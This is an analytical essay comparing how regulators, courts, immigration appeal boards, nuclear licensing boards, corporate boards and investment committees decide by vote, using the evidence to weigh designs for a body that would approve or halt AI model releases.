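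Sarepta had already benefited from such a decision in 2016, when Janet Woodcock, who headed the FDA's drug center, approved the company's first Duchenne treatment over reviewers' objections and a negative panel vote, according to MedCity News. When Marks widened the use of Elevidys eight years later, Sarepta had still not completed the study meant to confirm the first drug's effect on muscles. These cases became famous because they were disputed, so they can't show how often officials who overrule their staff are wrong.

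### A voting council under the commissioner

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a voucher programme that aimed to cut reviews of drugs serving national priorities from 10–12 months to one or two. A council of senior officials votes on each application under rules in the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026). The council recommends approval or refusal by a simple majority of the members present, and the rules set no quorum. If the vote ties, the director of the center that handles the drug, who can also vote, decides what the council recommends. The director then makes a separate recommendation, with written reasons, which may differ from the council's.

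The commissioner chairs the council and moderates its discussions but does not vote on approvals. The members are still less independent of him than this might suggest. They include his principal deputy, his principal medical adviser and his senior adviser on clinical science, and CSPI (2026), a consumer advocacy group, points out that many of the members report directly to him. One official hears colleagues' views and then chooses, without a vote, which drugs receive a voucher.

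The programme sped up some decisions. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) counts 22 vouchers and 12 approvals, several of which came at least eight months sooner than usual. This is the best evidence here that a determined head can shorten long reviews. However, the chosen drugs also got early review of partial applications and closer contact with staff, so the gain may have come from extra attention rather than from the way officials decided. RAPS's *DIA* reports that Peter Stein, a former head of the office for new drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". It is too early to know whether the fast approvals will lead to more safety problems.

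Speed also made the programme easier for politicians to use. McGovern describes concerns that companies got preferential treatment if they met President Trump's demands, such as lower prices. In April 2026 Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and CSPI notes that the agency announced three such vouchers six days later. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* quotes experts who worry about decisions by "fiat". Their example is the agency's refusal to review a Moderna flu vaccine, which it reversed after Trump reportedly spoke to Makary. A commission whose members the president can dismiss might also give in, but he would have to persuade more people.

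The agency has had no commissioner since Makary left in May 2026. It has awarded no vouchers since then, and the council did not vet the two most recently approved drugs, according to a Reuters report that McGovern summarises. The health department denies that it has shelved the programme. The agency has still approved five of the voucher drugs since May, because lower officials hold the power to approve. Such delegation protects an agency with a single head against a vacancy better than a fixed quorum protects a commission.

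### Europe's committee

The European Medicines Agency refers new drugs to a committee with one member from each EU country and up to five additional experts. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a favourable opinion needs an absolute majority of all members entitled to vote, so an absence counts against the drug. The agency publishes the names of members who disagree and their reasons. The European Commission makes the binding decision and nearly always follows the committee's opinion.

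The FDA reviewed new drugs faster than European regulators did from 2011 to 2015, with a median total review time of 306 days compared with 383, Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017. Voting is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because the European Commission has up to 67 days to turn an opinion into a decision, and the two systems differ in how they handle urgent drugs and in how long companies take to answer questions.

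Later safety problems are an even weaker measure of accuracy. Another study by Downing's group followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, and 71 of them (32%) later received a serious safety warning or, in three cases, left the market. A warning does not prove that approval was a mistake, since many useful drugs carry one, and an agency that monitors patients closely will issue more of them. Comparing this rate with a European one would not help much in judging the effect of voting, because the FDA and its European counterpart reach the same verdict on more than 90% of the applications that both consider. These figures also leave out drugs that were wrongly refused.

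The FDA approved Elevidys, but the European committee recommended against it in July 2025. By then the committee knew the larger trial's result and had learned of the first deaths. The FDA had decided without knowing about the deaths, so the committee's better answer does not show that its procedure was better.

### Students as central bankers

Laboratory experiments avoid most of these problems because everyone faces the same task and the researchers know the right answer. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan 2000, published as an article in 2005) compared the decisions Princeton students made alone and in groups of five. Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, expected groups to be slower.

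In the first experiment, students drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At some point the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to say which colour. They lost 60 points for a wrong answer and one point for each ball they drew after the change. In the second experiment, they set interest rates for a simulated economy and had to notice and react to a hidden shock. Each student played both alone and in a group, so differences in talent can't explain the results.

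Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), in *Committees Versus Individuals*, ran a similar interest-rate game at the London School of Economics with 170 students in 34 groups. Each member voted for a rate, and the computer used the middle vote. A perfect score was 100, and very poor play could score below zero.

| Experiment | Measure | One person | Group of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinder and Morgan, urn | Wrong answers | 15.7% | 10.7% |
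| Blinder and Morgan, urn | Balls drawn between the change and the answer | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Blinder and Morgan, interest rates | First move in the wrong direction | 15.7% | 9.5% |
| Blinder and Morgan, interest rates | Quarters between the shock and the first move | 2.45 | 2.30 |
| Lombardelli and colleagues, interest rates | Average score | 41 | 68 |

Groups were more accurate than individuals in both of Blinder and Morgan's experiments and needed no more information to decide. But Blinder and Morgan measured speed in balls drawn or simulated quarters, not minutes. They did not time the sessions, though they were quite certain that groups took longer. The result is therefore evidence against the complaint that committees keep asking for more data, but not against the complaint that they spend hours talking. Both kinds of delay matter to a release body, because waiting for another test and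 scheduling a meeting each take time.

The groups improved less than the formula for independent votes predicts. If five people who are each wrong 15.7% of the time voted independently, their majority would be wrong only 3% of the time. The earlier model of bloc voting reproduces the real error rates if members share a single judgment in 51% of interest-rate decisions and 61% of urn decisions. These percentages are rough because the groups talked before deciding, but they are consistent with everyone having seen the same data.

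Lombardelli and colleagues also attributed part of the improvement to the middle vote, which cancels out a few bad players, and part to members learning by watching one another's votes. The committees did better than all their members except the best one, as measured by how people played alone at the end. Individuals often finished a round with a negative score, while only one committee round ended below zero, and only barely. For a body that mainly fears rare and very harmful mistakes, avoiding very low scores may matter more than a higher average.

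Talking did not help these committees. Those that could discuss their votes scored 67 on average and those that could not scored 69, a difference that chance could explain. The players all watched the same economy, so they may have had little to tell one another, whereas the members of Goeree and Yariv's groups had each seen a different ball.

In a follow-up experiment, Blinder and Morgan found no evidence that groups with a designated leader performed better than groups without one. This doesn't support the idea that a strong chair makes a commission more accurate, but students who led for an hour had none of a real chair's control over staff and agenda. The experiments also had a clear goal and quick feedback, which a body that decides on AI releases lacks.

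### When the post changes hands

Suppose an administrator has the accuracy of a single member in the earlier examples, and 5% of models are dangerous. If she thinks a false approval is less than about 3.6 times as bad as a false halt, she should approve every model, including those that worry her. If she puts the ratio above about 81, she should refuse every model, because even a reassuring review leaves a 1.2% chance of danger. The evidence affects her decision only if her ratio is between those values, so a new appointment could move a country from releasing everything to releasing nothing while the tests stayed the same. On a five-member commission whose members read the evidence alike and differ only in this ratio, the third most cautious member decides. Replacing one member can then move the deciding ratio no further than that of the next member on either side.

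Administrators also differ in skill. Suppose half of the candidates would let through 10% of dangerous models and the other half 30%. A country with one administrator gets one of those rates for her whole term. A commission of five members drawn at random from the same candidates, each judging independently and deciding by majority vote, would let through about 16% even if all five came from the weaker half, which has a 1 in 32 chance of happening. The commission's advantage shrinks if a president appoints people who think alike.

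The FDA's vouchers stopped when Makary left. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* reports that in July 2026 Kyle Diamantas, a senior official, backed away from policies Makary had announced in journal articles. A single head can make an agency's decisions consistent, but only while that person stays. Drug companies plan over ten years, so their plans can outlast an administrator's policies. An AI developer that built its safeguards around one administrator's standards could also see those standards reversed.

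A single head makes it easy to see who is responsible. Marks, for example, approved Elevidys, and his memos explain why. Whether this visibility improves decisions is less clear. He left in 2025 after a conflict with the health secretary over vaccines, not because of Elevidys. The Ash Council's argument assumes a superior who punishes bad decisions, but a president or secretary may instead punish decisions they dislike.

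If Congress gives one official authority over releases, as in Trahan's plan for an assistant secretary, it can limit how much depends on that person. It could require a panel to vote before every approval and have someone other than the official choose the panel. It could also require the official to publish the staff's objections and the reasons for overruling them. Another option is to divide the work as the nuclear commission does, where several members set the standards by vote and one person applies them in an emergency.

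## What do court panels show about rotating panels?

Rotating panels are harder to capture than a fixed commission, but the result of each case depends partly on which members are drawn. In contested areas of American law, panels of three Democratic appointees reach a liberal result 61% of the time, while panels of three Republican appointees do so 34% of the time. Panels also tend to shrink when cases pile up, as happened in US immigration appeals. The most promising version for AI releases is probably a panel of three that refers split decisions to the whole body.

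### How a case gets its judges

Each US federal court of appeals has between 6 and 29 active judges, three of whom hear a typical case. Court staff or a computer usually assign cases to panels at random, so neither the judges nor the lawyers choose which panel hears a case.

Assigning judges by lottery helps researchers separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the cases. Suppose one judge rules for workers twice as often as another. If lawyers could pick their judge, the gap might come from differences in the cases. With a lottery, both judges get a similar mix of strong and weak cases over the years, so a large gap has to come from the judges.

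Adam Chilton and Marin Levy compared real panels with simulated random ones in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* (2015), and found evidence that assignment was not always random. Ordinary scheduling may explain some of this. But in 1963 a judge on the Fifth Circuit accused his own court of stacking panels in civil rights cases. A body that votes on AI releases could avoid such suspicions by drawing its panels in public.

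### What colleagues do to a judge's vote

In *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, Revesz (1997) studied challenges to Environmental Protection Agency decisions. The party of the president who appointed a judge helped predict her vote, but the party of the presidents who appointed the other two judges on her panel predicted it better.

Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade (2003), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, extended the method to a dozen or so contested areas, including abortion, campaign finance, sex discrimination and environmental rules. (This is the same Sunstein who later proposed an AI commission.)

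| Judges on the panel | Liberal rulings |
|---|---|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |

When one Republican appointee sits with two Democratic appointees, the share of liberal rulings falls by 11 points, even though the two Democratic appointees have enough votes to decide the case. A lone Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees raises the share by 5 points. A party-balance requirement may therefore affect decisions more than a count of votes suggests, even where the minority can't block anything.

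Sunstein and colleagues suggest several reasons. Like-minded people who talk to one another tend to end up with more extreme views than they started with. A colleague from the other side may point out that the panel is about to ignore existing law. The majority also influences the lone judge, who often signs its opinion either because it persuades her or because dissenting isn't worth the trouble. We can't tell which from the votes alone.

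The pattern has exceptions. In criminal appeals, property takings and disputes over federal power, appointees of both parties voted alike. On abortion and the death penalty they differed, but their colleagues on the panel did not influence their votes. If AI risk becomes a matter of fixed conviction, mixing members with different views will moderate a panel's decisions much less. Sunstein and colleagues chose areas where they expected disagreement, so the gaps between the parties' appointees are larger than they would be in a random sample of cases. In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), they and Andres Sawicki found the same overall pattern in 6,408 decisions.

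The evidence in a case still matters a great deal. In *The Value of Information in the Court* (2012), Iaryczower and Shum applied a statistical model to the US Supreme Court, where all nine justices sit together. They inferred each justice's initial leaning and estimated that her own assessment of the case overturned it 44% of the time. The estimate depends on the model, because nobody observes what a justice would have done without the case file. Hansen and colleagues (2015) reproduced the calculation, but their re-estimation of the same data raised doubts about how robust the results are.

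The makeup of judicial panels would affect even a release body that does not use panels, since developers could challenge its orders in court. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (2009) notes that panels of Democratic appointees were especially likely to strike down the George W. Bush administration's conservative decisions.

### Asylum and the luck of the draw

The largest differences appear among American immigration judges, who decide asylum claims alone. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, analysed some 140,000 of their decisions. In the Miami court, one judge granted 5% of Colombian applicants' claims and another granted 88%. Female judges granted asylum to about 54% of applicants and male judges to about 37%.

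Random assignment gives a lower limit on error even when nobody knows the right answers. If the two Miami judges had similar cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so together they would make at least 83 mistakes per 100 cases, an average error rate of more than 41%. By the same reasoning, the gap between 61% and 34% implies an average error rate of at least 13.5% for the two kinds of single-party panel, if each case had one right answer.

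This would partly solve a problem for a release body, which can't observe how a refused model would have behaved. But to reliably detect a gap as large as 61% against 34%, researchers need about 50 decisions from each kind of panel. If the pool were evenly split and panels formed at random, only one panel in eight would consist entirely of a given side, so the body would have to decide about 400 releases. A quicker check is to have two panels judge the same models without conferring and count how often they disagree.

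### From three members to one

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, reviews the decisions of immigration judges. It gave up panel review in some cases to decide them faster. *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026), an interim rule from the Executive Office for Immigration Review, gives the department's account. New appeals and motions rose from fewer than 3,000 in 1984 to more than 28,000 in 1998, and panels of three had been deciding most of them. In 1999 the department allowed a single member to affirm a decision without writing an opinion, and in 2002 it required this whenever a case met certain criteria. It also cut the board from 23 authorised members to 11.

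The board's productivity did rise 50% in fiscal year 2001. It had more than 55,000 pending cases when the 2002 changes came in and 37,285 in fiscal year 2015.

The effect on accuracy looks worse. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney, which studied the changes for the American Bar Association in 2003, found that immigrants won about one appeal in four before the spring of 2002 and about one in ten afterwards. A change in the cases probably doesn't explain such a sudden drop.

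Petitions to the courts against the board's decisions then rose from fewer than 2,000 in 2001 to more than 12,000 in 2005. In *Benslimane v. Gonzales* (2005), Judge Richard Posner wrote that the Seventh Circuit had reversed the board, at least in part, in 40% of the 136 petitions it decided on the merits in a year, compared with 18% of other civil cases that the government had won in a lower court. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that the share of asylum cases that appeal courts sent back in 2004 and 2005 ranged from about 2% in the Fourth Circuit to about 36% in the Seventh. The reversal rate therefore depends on the judges as well as the board, but the extra petitions still moved some of the work the board had saved to the courts.

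A panel of three reviewers from the earlier examples, deciding by majority, approves 10.4% of dangerous models and refuses 6.1% of safe ones. One reviewer alone approves 20% and refuses 15%. Replacing panels of three with single reviewers lets a release body decide three times as many cases with the same people, but at about twice the rate of false approvals and two and a half times the rate of false halts.

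Even the gain in speed is doubtful for individual cases. In 2012 the department's inspector general found that the board reported an average of 54 days for cases with one reviewer and 76 days for cases with three, but had started the clock at different points. Measured from beginning to end, the cases took 372 and 361 days respectively. Single reviewers were no faster, even though harder cases go to three members. Most of the year must have gone on steps that do not depend on how many people vote.

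By the end of fiscal year 2025 the backlog had reached 202,946 cases. The department had expanded the board to 28 seats, then cut it to 15 in 2025. The smaller board completed more cases: 11,473 in the last quarter of that year, with 10 to 13 members and six temporary ones, compared with 8,405 in the first quarter, with 28 members. Output per member more than doubled, but nobody has published a measure of how accurate those decisions were.

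The department argues that the board rarely changes anything. Between October 2023 and September 2025, the board sustained 123 of 55,065 appeals on the merits, or about 0.2%. This count excludes cases that the board sent back to the judge. Such a low rate could mean that the first judges are nearly always right, or that the reviewers don't look hard enough to find mistakes.

### Dismissal unless the full board objects

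The interim rule of February 2026 went further by requiring the board to dismiss an appeal unless a majority of its permanent members votes to accept it (quoted in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). One member either dismisses the appeal "without further consideration" or refers it to the full board, which must vote within 10 days of the filing. If it doesn't, the appeal counts as dismissed and the immigration judge's decision stands.

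Former judges and board members told the court that people file about 400 appeals a day. If 15 members split these evenly, each gets about 27, which leaves 18 minutes per appeal in an eight-hour day with no other work. Before any vote, a clerk has to register the appeal, a staff lawyer has to read the record, and a member has to decide whether to refer it.

The default also makes review less likely when members are busy. On a board of 15, accepting a case takes eight votes. Suppose each member independently has a 60% chance of thinking a case deserves a hearing. The motion fails 21% of the time if everybody votes, and 56% of the time if each member also misses the deadline one time in five.

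Judge Randolph Moss struck down this part of the rule on 8 March 2026, the day before it was due to take effect. He also struck down a cut in the time to appeal from 30 days to 10 and a provision that waived any issue missing from the first notice. He concluded that the overwhelming majority of appeals would get no meaningful consideration, but his ruling rested on the department's failure to ask for public comment first. He did not decide whether the rule was otherwise lawful.

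The surviving parts include deadlines, which *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) lists as 90 days for a single member and 180 for a panel of three, counted from the completion of the record. If a member or panel misses the deadline, the board's chairman must take over the case or refer it to the Attorney General. A body with that rule always reaches a decision, but when a panel is slow, one official decides the case instead of the panel.

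The department then took comments and published a final rule on 17 November. NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026) lists the rule as taking effect on 17 December. *The BIA Appeal Deadline Becomes 10 Days on December 17* (Lerner, 2026) reports that it restores all three provisions, with 30 days to appeal for most asylum cases. Six days later the board overruled its own precedent and held that it has no power to excuse a late appeal. Opponents can still ask the courts to decide the question that Judge Moss left open.

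A release body could drift the same way without anyone proposing it at the outset. It might start with panels of three, fall behind, let one member clear routine models, and end up with a rule that the first reviewer's decision stands unless the others object in time. Legislators can guard against this by fixing the panel size in the statute and starting any deadline for full review only once every member has the file.

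### Nuclear licensing boards

The closest existing model for technical decisions is the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. Since 1962 the Atomic Energy Act has let the nuclear regulator appoint three-member boards to hear licensing disputes. One member must know how to run a hearing, and two must have technical or other qualifications that suit the issues. The pool includes lawyers, physicists, engineers and environmental scientists. The chief judge picks members to fit the case rather than at random, so researchers can't study these boards the way they study appeal courts.

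These boards hear only the specific objections that opponents raise, not the whole application, and the nuclear commission can review their decisions. A similar body would be less useful for AI releases, since a model with no organised opponents might never get a hearing.

Licensing times have varied widely. Louisiana Energy Services applied in 1991 to build a uranium enrichment plant and gave up in 1998, after a board had ruled against it. Private Fuel Storage applied in 1997 to store spent reactor fuel in Utah and got its licence in 2006. When Louisiana Energy Services applied again in December 2003, this time in New Mexico, the commission set a schedule in advance, and the company got its licence in June 2006. Staff reviews and lawsuits took up part of each period, so the boards do not account for all of the time. The New Mexico case suggests that a fixed schedule helps, but two and a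 half years is still longer than the useful life of many AI models.

The Utah case also shows how a panel handles a numerical safety limit. Fighter jets flew near the site, and the limit on the probability of a serious crash was one in a million per year. In 2003 the board found the risk too high. In 2005, after evidence about whether a crash would break open the casks, it accepted the risk by two votes to one, with one of its technical members dissenting. The commission let the result stand. The facility was never built, so the disagreement about the risk was never tested.

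### Drawing reviewers for AI models

If a release body draws three reviewers for each model from a pool of 15, a developer that has won over three of the 15 would hold a majority on only 8% of panels. It would need eight of the 15 to hold a majority on at least half the panels. On a fixed five-member commission, three allies would always be a majority. Rotation protects the body only until the developer learns who is on the panel, because it then needs to persuade just two people. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, names its judges on the morning of the argument. Reviewers need weeks with the evidence, so a release body would have to name them earlier and either keep the names confidential or ban contact outside the record.

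A lottery doesn't help if one person controls the pool. Every member of the immigration board is the Attorney General's delegate. When the board shrank after 2002, the members who lost their seats were mostly those who had ruled for immigrants most often, according to a 2004 analysis by Peter Levinson. Federal judges, who hold their posts for life, do seem to be independent. Revesz's *Congressional Influence on Judicial Behavior* covered challenges to the health and safety decisions of twenty agencies from 1970 to 1996, and found no significant sign that judges' ideological divisions changed with the party in control of Congress or the presidency. Immigration judges have less security. The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that the president can remove them at will, and the full Federal Circuit agreed to review that ruling, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges'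 Firing Challenge*. Reviewers inside a federal AI agency might well be in the same position, whatever their title.

Rotating panels are more independent but less consistent. Suppose the pool is split between strict and lenient reviewers, like the earlier candidates for administrator. A panel of three strict members would approve about 3% of dangerous models, and a panel of three lenient members about 22%. A developer could not plan around such differences and would have a strong reason to try again. If it could submit an unchanged model to three new panels in turn, a dangerous model would be approved 28% of the time. The panel that refused a model should therefore review it if it is resubmitted.

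There may be few people who understand these systems and have no tie to a developer. A pool of four hearing specialists and eight technical experts allows 112 different panels built like the nuclear boards. If half of the technical experts have worked for a particular developer or hold its shares, only 24 panels remain for its models, and each remaining technical expert sits on half of them. The developer would soon know its reviewers nearly as well as if they were permanent. Adding part-time academics to the pool would help, but they would need time and security clearances.

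Rotation also makes it harder to retain knowledge from earlier reviews. The members who approved one model on condition that the developer fix a weakness may not be on the panel that reviews its successor. In most federal circuits, a panel's published decision binds later panels, so its reasoning carries over even when the members change. Permanent staff who follow one developer from model to model would preserve more, though they would also gain influence over panels that know the history less well. Another option is to keep one member from the previous panel and draw the other two.

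### When the whole body should decide

Courts can correct a panel's decision by rehearing the case "en banc", as a full court. A majority of a circuit's active judges can order this, usually to keep decisions consistent or to settle an important question, and they do so in well under 1% of cases. The Ninth Circuit has too many judges for one bench, so its chief judge sits with ten others drawn by lot. Similarly, on the immigration board, one member handles a routine case, three handle a case that is novel or needs a precedent, and a majority of the permanent members can have the whole board hear a case.

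A release body that makes a handful of decisions a month can use full review far more often than a court. Under one simple rule, a unanimous panel of three decides alone, but if the panel splits, the other six members of a nine-person body also vote and the majority of all nine decides. The table uses the same reviewers as before, with independent errors and 5% of models dangerous.

| Design | False approvals | False halts | Reviews per model |
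|---|---|---|---|
| One member from the pool | 20% | 15% | 1 |
| Panel of three, majority | 10.4% | 6.1% | 3 |
| Fixed board of five, majority | 5.8% | 2.7% | 5 |
| Panel of three, split votes go to all nine | 2.4% | 0.8% | 5.3 on average |
| All nine every time, majority | 2.0% | 0.6% | 9 |

Sending split votes to the full body gives nearly the accuracy of nine reviewers for little more work than five. The rule is less accurate when members make the same mistakes, because a unanimous panel's decision does not go to the full body. If members vote as a bloc 30% of the time, false approvals rise to 7.7%. An appeal by the safety staff, or by a few members outside the panel, would catch some of these errors.

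The trigger also depends on members being willing to disagree, and appeal judges often aren't. A reviewer who knows that her dissent will call in six colleagues may decide not to dissent. If members record private votes before they talk, the body could refer the case whenever those votes differ, even if the panel later agrees, so that the referral doesn't depend on anyone choosing to dissent.

Some decisions should go to the full membership regardless of the panel's vote, above all the publication of open weights, which nobody can reverse. The full membership should also vote on changes to the standards that later panels apply. In the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of M-K-* (2026), three members decided the case, and the wider membership voted separately on whether to publish the earlier decision in it. A similar division would let a few people settle one release quickly without binding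 the other members, but it wouldn't guarantee stable standards. Law360's *BIA Scraps Precedent Limiting In Absentia Removal Orders* describes the full board overturning a 25-year-old precedent on notices that immigrants never received. A release body whose membership changed could drop a safety standard by the same kind of vote. Requiring more votes to relax a standard than to tighten it would slow that down.

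## How do corporate boards and company committees vote on risky decisions?

Corporate boards nearly always vote unanimously, so the number of votes a board requires seldom decides the outcome. Investment firms do vary the number, and their results roughly match the mathematical prediction that stricter rules lead to fewer bad purchases and more missed opportunities. Technology companies show a different weakness, which is that a decision can have enough votes and still not last. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023 and took him back five days later, although no one questioned that they had enough votes to dismiss him.

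### How rarely directors disagree

Companies keep board minutes private, so most research on boards has to guess at what happens in meetings. For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) obtained a year of complete minutes, covering 1,037 decisions in total, from each of eleven Israeli companies that the state wholly or half owned. In the average company, at least one director voted differently from the others 3.3% of the time. Boards rejected the chief executive's proposal, wholly or in part, in 2.5% of cases, and in only 1% of cases when the proposal concerned the business itself. Management gave the board a single option 99% of the time.

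Directors had more influence than these figures suggest, because much of it came before the vote. They asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative on another 8%. Two of the boards thought a proposed budget was far too large. One made the chief executive write a new one. The other approved the budget its chief executive wanted after he told the directors that their interference came close to a vote of no confidence.

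Ministers appoint the directors of these companies, who earn a small fixed fee per meeting, so they may have less reason to object than directors elsewhere. For comparison, China's securities regulator has required listed companies since 2004 to publish the name and reasons of any independent director who dissents. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case from 2004 to 2012 and found dissent in about 0.6% of board meetings. Usually only one independent director objected, and 92% of the contested proposals passed anyway.

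Companies reappointed only 45% of the directors who dissented, compared with 56% of their colleagues who did not. First-term directors, who still needed management's support for a second term, dissented less than second-term directors voting on the same proposal. Lawyers dissented most often, and the heads of other companies least often.

The dissents still had an effect, because other people read the disclosures. Share prices fell by about 2% to 2.6% around the announcement, banks lent the companies less, and the regulator almost always opened an investigation. Fear of the regulator also affects votes. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, a study of Chinese boards in *Management Science*, found that independent directors opposed management more often after they saw another director in their network punished for negligence.

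### What a supermajority would change

A unanimity rule could have blocked at most 3.3% of the Israeli directors' decisions, if they had voted the same way under it. By comparison, the five independent reviewers in the earlier examples would all agree on only 44% of models. A typical Chinese board has nine members, so one dissenter leaves eight votes in favour, which meets any threshold short of unanimity.

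Such high agreement may mean that management brings only proposals it knows will pass, having fixed or dropped the others, or that directors approve things they doubt. Jiang and colleagues found signs of the first, as managers seem less likely to put a dubious proposal to directors who are ready to confront them. The budget story is an example of the second. A release body with a 97% approval rate could not tell from its votes alone which was happening. It would also need to log the models that developers withdrew or changed after talking to reviewers.

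A stricter threshold could matter before the vote, because management would have to satisfy the most doubtful director instead of the middle one. That only works if the doubtful director is willing to hold out, and these records suggest that few directors are. I expect a supermajority rule on a company board to do little by itself.

Giving directors more than one option might help more. A charter could require management to present staff-only use or limited access as options alongside full release. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that directors who asked for alternatives usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. When one board had to choose between two sets of accounting assumptions, it refused for months and told the parties to agree among themselves.

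### Blocking a good option to keep a later one

A board can also fail to act when all its directors agree on what would be better. *Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) explains how, using a model in which directors vote by simple majority at two dates. Each time, they choose between the current policy and one alternative. A policy could be a plan or a chief executive, and all directors agree on its value to the company, which is between 0 and 1. Each director also has a favourite type of policy, which gives her a private benefit b if the board adopts it. Her favourite becomes available at the second date with probability p, and she gives that date a weight of δ relative to the first. No majority shares a favourite.

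Suppose the current policy is worth 0.2 and the alternative 0.6, and neither is any director's favourite. At a second date a new option will come up, and its value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each director has a 30% chance that the new option is her favourite (p = 0.3), which would make it worth an extra 4 to her (b = 4), and she gives the second date twice the weight of the first (δ = 2). The board will adopt the new option only if it is worth more than the policy in place, which happens 80% of the time if the board has kept the current policy and 40% of the time if it has switched. Keeping the worse policy therefore doubles a director's chance of getting her favourite, and her expected payoff is 3.16 if the board keeps it and 2.92 if it switches. Every director faces the same payoffs, so they all vote against the alternative even though they all know it is better.

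In general, the board keeps the worse policy when

p × b ≥ 1/δ + (v₀ + v₁)/2

where v₀ and v₁ are the values of the current policy and the better alternative. In the example the left side is 1.2 and the right side 0.9. The same condition can make directors replace a good policy with a worse one that will be easier to remove. Directors need strong private preferences for either to happen, since the benefit in the example is four times the best possible value to the company. Shorter terms help, because directors then care less about the second date. So does a majority with the same favourite, but that majority will impose its bias.

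The theory fits what happened at Uber in 2017, when the company went months without a chief executive. Columbia Business School's *The Key to Solving Deadlocked Boards* recounts that Meg Whitman, a leading candidate, withdrew because the board was "still too fractured to make progress". Some people argued at the time that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, wanted a weak successor so that he could return. One company's experience is not enough to test the theory, and Donaldson and colleagues offer no data on votes, but they cite a survey in which 67% of directors said their board had been unable to decide some issue. That is compatible with the very low dissent rates above, because a stuck issue may never reach a vote.

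For a release body, the danger is mainly in votes on standards. Members who want much stricter tests and members who want much looser ones might both reject a decent compromise because it would be hard to replace, leaving a poor standard in force. Approving a single AI model limits later choices less, apart from the precedent it sets. In the theoretical model, putting an expiry date on every standard would remove this motive, because a standard adopted now would lapse before the next vote and could not block anyone's preferred one later. But if the body failed to agree in time, it would have no standard at all.

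### Fund managers who need each other's consent

Stock-picking funds are one of the few places where researchers can count both bad purchases and missed opportunities, because they can check the later prices of stocks a fund turned down. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, used 153,457 purchases by 609 American mutual funds to run the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's theory of committees. He sorted the funds by whether one manager ran them, several managers had to agree, or several could each buy alone. He counted a purchase as bad if the stock did worse than the average of those the fund could have bought, and an opportunity as missed if the fund passed over a stock that did better than that average. He then compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the same stocks.

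In the table, a higher score means more error than a random portfolio would make, measured in standard deviations.

| Who decides | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Missed opportunities | Bad purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several managers | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| A single manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| All managers together | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | +0.10 |

Funds that needed consensus made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones than funds where any manager could buy alone, as the theory predicts. Funds with a single manager fell in between, but the difference between them and the consensus funds could be due to chance. The effects were small, with decision structure accounting for less than 1% of the variation in either error. Csaszar had to assume that a fund used consensus if its description named several managers without explaining how they worked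 together.

In every row the two scores add up to about zero, so no structure beat random picking overall. A voting rule can't supply knowledge that the voters lack. Suppose five reviewers each independently approve 60% of models, whether the models are safe or dangerous. A simple majority approves 68% of the dangerous models and wrongly halts 32% of the safe ones. Unanimity approves 8% of the dangerous models and halts 92% of the safe ones. Under any threshold, the share of dangerous models approved and the share of safe models halted add up to 100%. If current tests reveal little about some danger, a stricter vote on it means releasing fewer models, both safe and dangerous.

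Having more than one person decide may still be worthwhile when one kind of error is much worse than the other. A fund has no reason to prefer either error, because missing a dollar of gain costs it the same as losing a dollar. It might as well pay for one manager, as more than half of the funds studied did, but a body that approves or halts AI releases can't treat its errors as equal.

### Venture partners who don't

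Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, often let a single partner approve an early investment instead of requiring consensus. In *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), Malenko, Nanda and colleagues surveyed 55 of the largest American firms, and 35 replied. For seed deals, the earliest investments, 60% let one partner go ahead whatever the others think, and another 30% do so unless somebody vetoes the deal. Only 20% let a single "champion" decide at the next stage, and fewer still for mature companies. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the same partners are changing the rule to suit the deal.

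Venture capital firms that let one partner approve an investment say they do so to "catch outliers", according to the final version of *Catching outliers*. More than half of start-ups with venture funding fail completely, and a few return enormous sums. Each partner may judge a different feature, such as the team, the product or the market. When extreme values are common enough, an exceptional company is more likely to have one extraordinary strength than to be very good at everything. Most partners will therefore find it mediocre, and a majority vote will reject it. In a calculation for a firm with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of at least one tenfold return was 55.7% if one champion could decide, 20.2% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity.

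The argument assumes that partners want the same thing. If each partner gains personally from having her own projects funded, she will champion poor ones, and a majority vote becomes the better choice. An AI developer's product team seems to have a clear conflict of interest of this kind, because its members' bonuses or reputations depend on a launch.

### When the extreme outcome is a loss

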